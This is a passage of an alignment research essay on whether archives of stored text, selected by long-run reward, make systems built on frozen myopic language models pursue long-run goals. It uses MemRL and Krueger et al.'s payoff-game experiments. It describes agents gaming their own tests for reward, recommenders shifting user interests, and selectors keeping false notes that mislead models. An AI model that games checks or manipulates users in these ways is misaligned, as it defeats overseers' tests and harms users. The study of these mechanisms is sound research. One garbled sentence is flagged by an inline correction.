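# Whether selecting stored text by long-run results makes a system built on a myopic model non-myopic

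## What is a myopic model, and what is the loop around it?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numerical weights, which determine its behaviour. Once the weights stop changing, the model is frozen and retains nothing from one use to the next. Anything it needs from an earlier job has to reach it as text, such as an instruction, a note on what went wrong last time, or a piece of working code. Some builders of AI agents (systems in which a model acts through tools over many turns) therefore store such texts outside the model and use a procedure to choose which ones it reads. The system can then improve while the model stays the same.

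In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a *myopic* model is one that takes only the present turn into account. Some researchers have hoped to build safe systems out of such models. The store of texts complicates that hope if the selection procedure keeps texts whose use led to good results over many turns and drops the others. Part of the system then responds to long-run results, although the model does not. Is the system as a whole an optimizer of long-run outcomes, and in what sense of "optimizer"? If it is, the long-run aim could lie in the model, the stored text, the selection procedure, or only the combination.

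### One cycle of the loop

The archive is the set of stored texts that later turns can read. The selector is the procedure that ranks these texts by a score, called their fitness, to decide which to keep, retrieve or copy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, built a system with all of these parts. Each entry in its archive has three fields: an intent (a request the system met earlier), an experience (a record of an attempt at it, such as a successful solution), and a number Q (the estimated reward when the model uses that experience on similar requests). One cycle runs as follows.

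1. A request arrives. The selector compares it with the stored intents and keeps the most similar ones as candidates. If nothing is similar enough, the model works without any memory.
2. The selector ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of similarity and Q, and places the top few in front of the model.
3. The frozen model reads the request and the memories, and acts.
4. The environment returns a reward r, for example for code that runs.
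5. The selector revalues each memory that the model read, by the rule $Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. With α at 0.1, a memory valued at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success worth 1 and falls to 0.45 after a failure worth 0.
6. A language model summarises the new attempt, and the summary enters the archive with a starting value of its own.

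Zhang and colleagues write the behaviour of the whole system as one formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \mu(m \mid s, \mathcal{M})\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, m)$$

The left side is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s with archive M. On the right, μ is the probability that the selector picks memory m, and p is the probability that the model takes action a given m. Learning never changes p. It changes only μ and the contents of the archive, but this is enough to change the left side, which describes the system's behavior.

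Other selectors copy and delete items instead of revaluing them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. At fixed intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to every learner's settings. The learning inside each run is the inner loop, and the selection among runs is the outer loop. This outer loop copies weights, so the learners themselves change, whereas a selector that copies prompts or notes leaves the model unchanged. The two arrangements are otherwise alike, so the small payoff game that Krueger and colleagues used as a test is also relevant to stored text.

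Whether the agent gives up immediate score for later gains depends largely on the scoring horizon, which is the number of turns whose results count towards a text's fitness. For example, an agent that maintains a computer program might have two notes in its archive. The first is an instruction to patch each fault as fast as possible, and the second is to spend part of every turn writing tests, which lowers that turn's score and raises the scores of later ones. A selector that scores only the turn in which the model read the note will favour the first. A selector that adds up the scores of twenty turns may favour the second, and the agent will then keep writing tests even though the model inside it never took later turns into account.

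Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would come to perform the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and is otherwise *hidden*. In the example, the incentive to write tests is present throughout. It is hidden from the model, but the twenty-turn selector can respond to it.

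### What counts as myopia

A model has per-turn myopia if the effects of its output on later turns play no part in what it outputs now. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, gives this an exact form. An ordinary learner aims at the sum

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, define myopic optimisation as the case γ = 0. Every term but the first drops out.

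A myopic model still affects the future. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled formalizes this in *Transforming myopic optimization to ordinary optimization* (2021) with a loss function L(m, d), where d is the model already in use, which has shaped the data, and m is its replacement. Each round of training looks for the m with the lowest loss while holding d fixed. The new model will then change the data, perhaps a lot, but that effect plays no part in selecting it.

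The word "myopia" gets attached to three different properties, and arguments about language models often slide from one to another.

Training a model on one-turn scores does not guarantee that the resulting model is myopic. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger argue that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody has yet said precisely what myopic cognition is. Farquhar and colleagues also allow that a myopically trained agent can follow policies that work over long stretches, much as models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs.

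If a model has values, per-turn myopia means that the finished model values only the present turn.

*Not predicting the future* is a much stronger condition, and hardly any useful model meets it. The pseudonymous researcher janus, in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), calls it cognitive myopia and gives chess as the counterexample. A model predicts the next move in a game better if it works out how the opponent will reply several moves on, so modelling the future helps with the immediate task. Kinniment makes the same distinction in a forum comment, saying that a model that minimises only its error on the next token (the word fragment a language model produces at each step) may still model many tokens beyond it. The agent in the example above could therefore foresee that a quick patch will cause trouble in ten turns' time and still be myopic, because the forecast gives it no reason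 to act differently.

janus argues that language models are not myopic even from one token to the next. In the usual architecture, later positions can use the computation done at earlier ones, so training shapes that computation partly to improve later predictions. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts to retrieve facts about the tower at once, although it hardly needs them to guess that the next word is "is". At the company Conjecture, janus and others trained four models with this flow of information blocked and four ordinary ones, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking it reduced performance slightly at the smallest size and more as the models grew. They published no figures, and janus warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

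Does that count against per-turn myopia? I doubt would be the wrong reading of the evidence.

[Correction: the two sentences directly above, beginning "Does that count", are garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

None of this counts against per-turn myopia, because it concerns the model's internal computation, not its choice of words. As for word choice, janus describes training on human text as consequence-blind. The model's outputs don't change the text it is trained on, so training never rewards it for writing a word that makes the following words easier to predict.

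### Two kinds of myopic model

A present-maximising model picks whatever it predicts will score best in the present turn. A text-following model carries out or continues the text it is given, without evaluating consequences, present or future.

Xu and Hubinger give a toy case in which a present-maximising model and a text-following model can act differently. Pressing a button brings +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. A present-maximising model presses it, but a text-following model follows whatever instruction is in its text, including an instruction to leave the button alone. The text-following model resembles Xu and Hubinger's standard example of a myopic agent, an imitator that does what a human would do and never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later. They also point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, even one that includes not pressing the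 button, so we learn rather little about a model's behaviour from knowing that it is myopic.

A present-maximising model may refrain from pressing for reasons that do not involve a selector. If it believes that its predecessors reason as it does, it may conclude that its refraining is correlated with theirs, so that by refraining it gives up 1 but avoids the −10. It may also refrain if the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000 and it is uncertain which step it is at. Once it assigns more than a 10% chance to being past step 1,000, pressing has a negative expected value even for the present turn alone. Xu and Hubinger add a stranger case, in which an agent suspects that its past self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and so accepts a small loss to benefit that past self. These cases depend on unusual beliefs or an unusual decision theory, but they show that a sacrifice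 of present reward does not by itself prove that a loop caused it.

### Why researchers wanted myopia, and whether models have it

A multi-step scheme needs an early move that leads to reward later. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that first writes tests and then code to pass them. It can make the tests trivially easy and collect the reward at the second step. An agent that gives no weight to the second step has no reason to do this, even if it knows how. They prove that their myopically optimised agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward but none to control later ones. Xu and Hubinger similarly hoped that myopia would guard against deception, which one can view as giving up reward now for reward later. The protection is partial, because cheating that earns reward within one step remains attractive, and removing an incentive from training does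 not guarantee that the behaviour never appears.

Nobody has shown that today's deployed models are per-turn myopic, and the way many are trained suggests they are not. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes a coding model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" (a context window is the span of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on the internal use of another model trained for long-running tasks. A reader's comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* connects such training to janus's argument, saying that once developers apply reinforcement learning to a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, each token feeds into later computation and the training is no longer consequence-blind.

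It is unsettled what such models aim at, if anything. In a forum essay, Anders and Alex think it most likely that near-future reward-seeking models will pursue reward within the current episode, and moderately likely that some will look beyond it. An episode can contain many turns, so neither kind is per-turn myopic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model closer to per-turn myopia, which cares only about the return on its current action. Such a model might be safer, because a single action gives it little opportunity to take over the world. But "return" here includes discounted later rewards, and when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, this model behaves just like one that pursues reward over the whole episode.

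The myopic model is thus an idealisation. It is useful because it isolates what the loop adds. If the model already took later turns into account, we could learn nothing about the selector from the system's far-sighted behaviour.

### What "breaks myopia" can mean

Someone who says that the loop breaks myopia may mean that the model's own dispositions change, so that it now gives weight to later turns. One could test this by taking the model out of the loop, removing the stored texts and seeing whether it still presses the button.

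A different claim is that *the whole system's behaviour favours the long run*. A system is a non-myopic optimizer in the weak sense if it reliably comes to give up present score for a larger later score. The test is how the system behaves with the loop running, regardless of what goes on inside.

The strongest claim is that *the whole system plans*, meaning it accepts a lower score now because some part of it predicts the later gain. This is the strong sense of "non-myopic optimizer", and it requires foresight, which a selector that only keeps what has worked may lack.

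The agent with two notes shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the note about tests wins under twenty-turn scoring, the system now favours the long run. The model's own dispositions are unchanged, however, because it patches quickly again when the note is removed. And if the note began as a random variation and survived on its results, nothing in the system need have predicted the benefit of tests.

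Frozen weights settle only part of the claim about dispositions. They fix the probability of each action for a given situation and text, which is the factor p in the formula of Zhang and colleagues, but the model's conduct can still change when the text changes. A model that follows text will write tests for as long as the note is in its context. This is a new disposition if the note counts as part of the agent, and an old disposition in new circumstances if the note counts as part of the agent's surroundings.

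## How can choosing among stored texts favour the future when no single output aims at it?

A selector can come to favour a note that worsens results now but improves them later, such as the note about writing tests. Krueger and colleagues' payoff game shows how this happens, using numbers small enough to check by hand.

The game is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this variant, the agent plays against its own previous move, so its reward each turn depends on both its current move and the one before.

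| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last turn | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last turn | +1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating. In either column, the reward is 1 higher if the learner cooperated last turn. Each defection therefore raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. With a discount factor of γ, that later loss counts as γ, so the learner cooperates if γ is above 1/2 and defects if it is below. A fully myopic learner, with γ = 0, should always defect.

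### Two notes in the archive

Krueger and colleagues ran the game with small learners and no text, but it is easy to adapt to text. Suppose an archive holds two notes, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and a model follows whichever one the selector supplies. The model follows each note for T turns. At the start, the previous move is equally likely to have been cooperate or defect. The selector adds up the rewards and keeps the note with the higher total.

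The cooperating note earns 0 or −1 in its first turn, averaging −1/2, and 0 in every later turn, so its average total is −1/2 for any T. The defecting note earns +1/2 or −1/2 in its first turn, averaging 0, and −1/2 in every later turn, so its average total is −(T−1)/2.

| Scoring horizon T | "Always cooperate" | "Always defect" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/2 | 0 | defect |
| 2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | tie |
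| 3 | −1/2 | −1 | cooperate |
| 10 | −1/2 | −9/2 | cooperate |

The model, notes and payoffs are the same in every row. Lengthening the horizon from one turn to three is enough to reverse the selector's choice.

The result also depends on where each run begins. Suppose each note has its own environment, which keeps its state from one run to the next. The cooperating note then always starts after its own cooperation and earns 0 per turn, while the defecting note starts after its own defection and earns −1/2. Selection now favours cooperation at every horizon, including T = 1, because even a single turn's reward includes the effect of the same note's behaviour in the previous run.

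Swapping the environments after every turn has the opposite effect. Each note is now used where the other was just used, so the cooperating note always follows a defection and earns −1, while the defecting note follows a cooperation and earns +1/2. Defection therefore earns 3/2 more per turn, however long the horizon is. With many notes that move around at random, the gap narrows to 1/2 per turn but never closes, because both kinds of note are used in the same mixture of states.

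A single quantity covers these cases, apart from the direct swap. Let h be the share of scored turns in which a note finds the state that it left itself, and suppose that in the remaining turns the state has nothing to do with the note. Cooperating costs 1/2 in every turn and brings back 1 in a share h of them, so its advantage per turn is

$$h - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a random start and T turns, h is (T−1)/T, which exceeds 1/2 when T is above 2. With an inherited state h is 1, and with random rotation it is 0. A learner with discount factor γ faces the same threshold. In the selector, h sets how much of the next turn's effect counts, as γ does in that learner.

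The selector favours the future only as far as its scores extend, so a text that delays losses past that point will score well. A third note, "cooperate until the last scored turn, then defect", does this. From a random start it loses 1/2 on average in the first turn and gains 1/2 in the last, for a total of 0, which beats both of the other notes at any horizon of two turns or more. But if the next run inherits the state, the note's last defection lowers its score at the start of that run. It then scores −1/2 per run, which is worse than the 0 for "always cooperate".

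### What the selector needs

The notes in the archive have to differ. If every note reads "defect", no scoring rule can produce cooperation. The scores must also affect which notes the system uses later, through copying, deletion or retrieval, because otherwise they don't change behaviour.

For selection to favour the future, a text's later effects must count towards that text's own score. In the game, a long scoring horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Under random rotation, a selector that adds up a hundred turns still scores defection 50 points higher than cooperation, because the rewards for each cooperation go to whichever note comes next. With an inherited state, a selector that counts only one turn scores cooperation higher. A long horizon works if the text stays where its effects occur, and an environment that carries effects over can work without one.

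None of these conditions requires the model to predict anything, but they assume it follows the note, which a present-maximising model might not do.

### The experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already pointed out in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop version of the 2020 paper, that an outer loop could give a learner a hidden incentive to change its own task. In the announcement of a Cambridge talk on that version, Paolo Bova (2019) gave the example of a system that predicts when someone wants coffee. After learning that the person drinks coffee in the morning, it wakes them when they try to sleep in. This makes the prediction come true, though the policy looks worse in the short run.

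The 2020 paper turned this into "unit tests", which are environments simple enough that the results are easy to interpret. A learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity, too little data or bad luck. The paper therefore distinguishes whether an incentive is revealed or hidden from whether the learner *pursues* it, that is, actually performs the behaviour. A very simple environment mostly rules out these other causes, so a learner that passes the test by not pursuing the incentive has probably not had it revealed.

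One test uses supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict given targets. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction in any one step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next step and so be easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the whole variance of the first number from the expected error one step later. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a larger error now to reduce the later one.

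The other test is the payoff game. The policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. The agent does not observe its previous move, so it cannot react to it. The inner loop uses REINFORCE with γ = 0. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. A learner fails this test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because the designers wanted the incentive to cooperate to stay hidden.

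Without an outer loop, the learners in both tests almost always behaved myopically. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which repeatedly copies the best learners over the worst, large populations often behaved non-myopically. The performance measure stayed the same, so adding the selection step was enough to change the behaviour.

In these tests, population-based training scored each learner on the last step of the interval between two rounds of copying, not on its summed rewards, so the thresholds in the worked example do not apply directly. On that last step, a learner that cooperated throughout earns 0 and one that defected throughout earns −1/2. Cooperation therefore already wins at an interval of two steps, where the summed scores would tie.

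Two settings had a strong effect:

- Larger populations cooperated more. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. They had expected this effect, because a large population is more likely to contain an outlier that does exceptionally well by cooperating, and the outer loop then copies it.
- Shorter intervals also led to more cooperation, since they gave the outer loop more opportunities to act on the population.

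A shorter interval between rounds of copying produced more far-sighted behaviour because it gave the inner loop fewer steps in which to push every learner back towards defection before copying counteracted it. The score always covered one step, whatever the interval.

### Why cooperation appeared at an interval of one step

At an interval of one, each learner takes a step and receives a reward, and copying follows immediately, so the outer loop's time horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. If a longer horizon explained the cooperation, the population-based learners should have defected in this case, but they still cooperated.

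Krueger and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen, with the inner loop switched off. Five learners cooperate and earn 0 each, and then learner 1 switches to defecting. After each step, the selector copies the best learner over the worst, choosing arbitrarily among ties. The copied policy takes over the state left by the policy it replaces.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy made afterwards |
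|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, +1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, +1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
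| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | no change |

The paper describes the first two steps and says the cycle then repeats. The remaining rows follow from the same rules and show defection dying out. A defector does well for one turn by using up the good state left by earlier cooperation, but is then stuck with the bad state it created.

The same rules work against a lone cooperator in a population of defectors. It earns −1 in its first turn, the lowest reward of all, and the selector overwrites it before it can benefit. So at an interval of one, selection can preserve cooperation that is already common but cannot spread it from a single cooperator. At an interval of two, the lone cooperator survives because the selector scores its second move, which earns 0 while the defectors earn −1/2.

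To explain this puzzle, Krueger and colleagues hypothesised that at least two mechanisms are at work. One is selection over a longer period. The other is the correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it finds. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. In the worked example, this means that h is high. Population-based training overwrites only a fifth of the learners in each round, so the other four fifths continue to act in states produced by their own earlier actions.

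They then looked for algorithms that had only one of the two mechanisms. To isolate the longer time scale, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximised the summed reward of the last T steps. Non-myopic behaviour still appeared, but now only when T was greater than 1.

To study the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here each estimate is a simple average of past rewards. They again set γ to 0, and had the agent choose at random on one turn in ten. If the previous move were equally likely to be either, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent mostly repeats itself, so each action's average comes largely from turns that followed the same action. In 3 of the first 5 runs,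 the agent settled into cooperating on about 80–90% of turns.

The payoffs keep the two estimates in such a run close together, at around −0.07. During a spell of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns +1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time, which lowers the estimate again. The value −0.07 fits the observed behaviour well. An agent that cooperates on a share p of all turns earns −(1−p)/2 per turn in the long run, so −0.07 corresponds to cooperating on 86% of them.

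This result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues obtained it only by giving the agent one invented memory, of a defection following a defection, and fixing the starting state as cooperation. Without these, the agent always learned to defect. Even with them, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, a count that includes the first five. The behaviour persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last indefinitely. The experiment shows that a method which never adds up later rewards can still favour them, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. It is relevant to stored text because the value that MemRL keeps for each memory is also a running average of immediate rewards.

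### Moving learners away from their own consequences

If cooperation spreads because learners benefit from their own earlier moves, separating learners from the results of those moves should stop it. Krueger and colleagues do this with *context swapping*. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates then raises the next occupant's reward and lowers its own chances of being selected, because the outer loop ranks learners against one another.

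In the unit tests, this reduced non-myopic behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was the smallest population, 10 learners, at an interval of one step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. The Q-learning agents never settled into mostly cooperating.

It did not work in a more complicated setting, a toy simulation of news recommendation that Krueger and colleagues built with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article for the top position. The user's interest in that topic then rises, and if they already liked the topic, so does their loyalty to the service. Less loyal users visit less often. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise this score by predicting better, or by changing who visits and what they like until the clicks are easy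 to predict.

The outer loop compared 20 recommenders every 10 steps and copied the most accurate ones, without adjusting learning settings. Over 20 trials, it reached higher accuracy sooner, changed both the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Users would drift under any recommender in this simulation, so the relevant comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders under the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary ones below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong performers could exploit the incentive. Their results held for various parameter values, as long as the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the user base changed faster than people's interests.

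Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift that came with the outer loop, and mainly hampered learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. In the payoff game, a learner loses nothing by moving between copies because they all have the same rules and only two possible states. A stored note about a particular customer or codebase would be of little use elsewhere, so context swapping is an awkward remedy for deployed loops.

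### Copying weights and copying text

These experiments date from 2020 or earlier and used no language models. Their outer loop copied weights, so a learner that had come to cooperate would have kept that habit in any new environment. When the model is frozen, the habit is stored only in the note, so it would carry over only if the note did.

In the payoff game, the inner loop pushed every learner towards defection at every step, and selection had to undo that push faster than it built up. A frozen model does not learn between selections, so a note reading "cooperate" has the same effect on the hundredth turn as on the first, given the same circumstances. Selection might therefore need fewer trials and less frequent copying with a text-following model than it did in these tests. But the policy in the payoff game was one number, and half of all starting values already favoured cooperation.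 Useful texts are a tiny part of all possible texts, and something has to write them before a selector can keep them.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, discusses whether the test can be given directly to a language model. The test was designed to evaluate learning algorithms rather than finished models, which must somehow be given the goal. Putting the goal in a prompt makes the result hard to interpret, because it may depend heavily on the wording. The author prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0, and would treat it as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign if it still cooperated. A reader objects that the model might cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted person from its training text, and that nobody can yet separate such imitation from the model's own behaviour. The author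 suggests using material far from anything in the training data, such as an invented language.

A loop with an archive avoids part of this problem because the loop is itself a learning algorithm, even though the model inside it has stopped learning. The selector already applies the score, so the model needs no information about the goal. One could run the payoff game with notes in place of learners and see which notes remain. Cooperation would be the expected result if the loop's scores include later effects, whereas in a model fine-tuned with γ = 0 it would be alarming because nothing in the training rewarded it.

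### A fault in the objective or in what was learned?

AI alignment researchers often sort failures into outer and inner ones. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described the outer alignment problem as matching the training objective to what people want, and the inner alignment problem as matching the objective the model ends up pursuing to the training objective. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, distinguished the two failures in AXRP (2025) by whether training rewarded the bad behaviour. It did in an outer failure, whereas in an inner failure the unrewarded behaviour comes from a bias in what the model tends to learn.

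In the comments on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Hubinger argued that non-myopia can be either an outer or an inner alignment failure. It is an outer failure if it results from something like population-based training, which in his view explicitly rewards performance across episodes, and an inner failure if ordinary training still produces a non-myopic model. He found the inner case quite plausible, because an agent that cares about the future without limit may be simpler, and so easier to find in training, than one that stops caring at the end of an episode.

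Dai doubted that ordinary training would produce this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the present loss. Some of the weights presumably control how far ahead the model looks. If looking ahead increases the present loss, gradient descent should keep adjusting those weights until the model is fully myopic. Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor within an episode and relies on a sharp boundary at its end. An agent whose episodes affect one another might keep discounting rewards past that boundary instead of ignoring them. Dai suggested setting the discount factor to zero within the episode too. Ofer, another participant, agreed that his worry about behaviour across episodes did not apply to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which select for whatever persists.

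Hubinger's label fits the outer loop that summed rewards over T steps, because its stated objective included the future. It fits population-based training less well, because that procedure's objective scored only a single step, as the inner loop's did. It still produced cooperation, even at an interval of one. Filan's version handles this case better, since the outer loop favoured cooperation when it copied cooperators, whatever its designers had intended. Krueger and colleagues conclude more broadly that a performance measure specifies the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. By that account, someone inspecting a loop needs to know how it scores, what the selector copies, how often, and whether a text returns to the situation it created.

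The loop does not change a frozen model's weights, so it cannot cause an inner failure in Hubinger's sense that way. Any fault must be in the scoring and copying, in the texts, or in aims the model had before the loop began.

People also disagree about what selection produces. In a thought experiment from online discussions of myopia, developers train 100 AI stamp collectors and reward each one for the stamps it gathers that day. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. This outer loop is said to select for models that maximise stamps over all days. One reader objected that it selects for behaviour resembling whatever brought in stamps before. Such behaviour might be far-sighted in its effects even if no model calculates which action will yield the most stamps. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) allows for this possibility by distinguishing what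 a system is optimised to do (its purpose) from what it optimises for (its goal, if it has one). The paper defines a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally among options.

Another participant answered that the objection would not hold for long, because agents that plan will beat those that repeat past behaviour. A planner can adapt as soon as it foresees a change, whereas an agent acting from habit suffers losses until selection adjusts to the change. The objector replied that planning wins only under favourable conditions, such as sufficiently accurate estimates of value, and doubted that these conditions hold outside toy problems.

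The payoff game suggests where each of them is right. If the archive also held a note that read "work out which move will bring the most reward over the coming turns, and make it", a capable model following it would cooperate, just as it would under "always cooperate". The two notes would earn the same, so the selector would have no basis for preferring the planning note. If the rules then changed so that defection no longer reduced later rewards, and the model could see the change, the planning note would lead it to defect at once and gain 1/2 per turn, while "always cooperate" would keep losing until the selector had new scores to compare. Selection thus favours foresight to the extent that circumstances change faster than the selector can respond and the model's forecasts are good enough to act on.

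## Can a stored text make a myopic model act against its present interest?

Selection can only keep behaviour that the model produces. The worked example with two notes assumed that the model follows its note, but a model that values only the present turn has no reason to. In the payoff game, defecting brings 1/2 more in the current turn whatever happened in the last one, so a present-maximising model defects whether it reads "always cooperate" or "always defect". Both notes then average −(T−1)/2 over a run of T turns, and a selector has no basis for choosing between them, whether it counts one turn or a hundred.

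janus expects the same of such a model in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*: an agent that places no value on the future should be unwilling to give up immediate value for it. The 2020 experiments do not answer the objection, because their outer loop copied the learners themselves. A loop that copies text has to work with the dispositions the model already has.

### Models that carry out what they read

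The objection does not apply to a text-following model. Training on human text is consequence-blind, but janus points out that this does not limit the behaviour a model can produce. The text includes people who plan, save and seek power, so a model that predicts them well will write out their plans too. Similarly, a text-following model given the instruction "spend part of every turn writing tests" writes the tests, even if it has no interest in later turns.

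In practice, the model has to be capable of carrying out the policy, and the note has to override everything else in the context, such as a user's request for a quick fix. A selector can help with the second requirement, because among notes that give the same instruction in different words, it will tend to keep the wording that the model follows most reliably. The selector can therefore give a text-following model any long-run policy that the model can carry out and that a person or program has written down.

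### What selection can do with a present-maximising model

To see what remains open with the other kind of model, it helps to write the game's reward as

$$r_t = b\,d_t - d_{t-1}$$

where d is 1 for a defection and 0 for cooperation, and b is the immediate gain from defecting. In the original game b is 1/2. If b is 0, the two moves pay the same today, and nothing in the model's aim opposes a note that settles the matter. Suppose the note does settle it. From a random start, "always cooperate" then beats "always defect" by T−1 points, so any horizon above one turn is enough.

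Such ties may be common, because many scores are coarse. For example, two patches can both pass today's tests even though one will be far easier to maintain. A selector with a long horizon can fill the archive with notes that favour the maintainable patch, and a present-maximising model can follow them without lowering its present score. But the system as a whole gives up no present score either, so ties alone don't make it a non-myopic optimizer, even in the weak sense.

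Notes can also make the model more competent. Suppose it scores 5 on a repair without a note. A recipe for quick patches raises this score to 8 but doesn't affect later turns, while a method for finding the cause of a fault raises it to 6 and adds 1 to the score on every later turn. A selector that counts at least three later turns ranks the method above the recipe. If the selector then shows the model only the method, the model does the best it can with what it knows, but scores 6 instead of the 8 it could have scored with the recipe.

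The system gives up 2 points now for more later, as the weak sense requires, even though the model gives up nothing by its own standard. The selector causes this by controlling which instructions the model has. The method fails if the model reads both notes or already had the recipe.

### The false note

A note can also change which action a present-maximising model predicts will score best this turn. Suppose the archive holds an accurate note, "defecting scores 1/2 more this turn", and a false one, "cooperating scores 1 more this turn". A model that treats its notes as true defects after reading the accurate note and cooperates after reading the false one. The notes then get the same scores as plain instructions to defect and to cooperate, so the accurate note scores higher over one turn and the false note scores higher over three or more.

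In this game, defection always has the higher payoff today. So if the model cares only about today's payoffs and trusts what it reads, a selector with a long horizon will systematically keep false statements of those payoffs that lead it to cooperate.

A stored text can be misleading without anyone inventing a lie. In a record of many runs, cooperative turns mostly follow other cooperative turns and earn about 0, while defections in the middle of a run of defections earn −1/2. A model asked to summarise that record might well write that cooperation earns more reward. That is correct as a description of the averages but wrong as advice about the present turn, because the better reward came from the previous move. The Q-learning agents in the 2020 study went wrong in much the same way.

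How badly the note must exaggerate depends on how far the model trusts it. Let the model give weight w to the note and weight 1−w to its own correct estimate that cooperating costs 1/2 today. If the note puts the advantage of cooperating at c, the model cooperates when

$$c > \frac{1-w}{2w}$$

At equal weights, any c above 1/2 is enough. At a weight of one tenth, c must be above 4.5. No two rewards in the game differ by more than 1.5, so a model that knew the range could reject a note with such a large c as absurd.

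A false note cannot make the model act against its present interest if the model sees the true payoffs of both moves and acts on them. Seeing only the rewards it receives may not be enough. A model that keeps cooperating earns 0 each turn, so it soon learns that a note promising it a reward of 1 is false. But if the note reads "defecting loses you 1 today", a model that believes the note never defects, so it never learns that the note is false. To expose that note, the model has to try defecting, or someone has to test the note before it enters the archive.

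The argument so far rests on the rules of the game. The experiments below bear on its premises, mainly whether models trust and obey stored text, but they do not test whether a long scoring horizon favours false notes.

### Do current models obey selected text?

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether selection can make a model work against the task it has been given. Twenty agents ran on the same frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before each request). Each received the same arithmetic problem in every round, the difference of two products of five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid 1 unit per token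 it wrote, with no fine for wrong answers.

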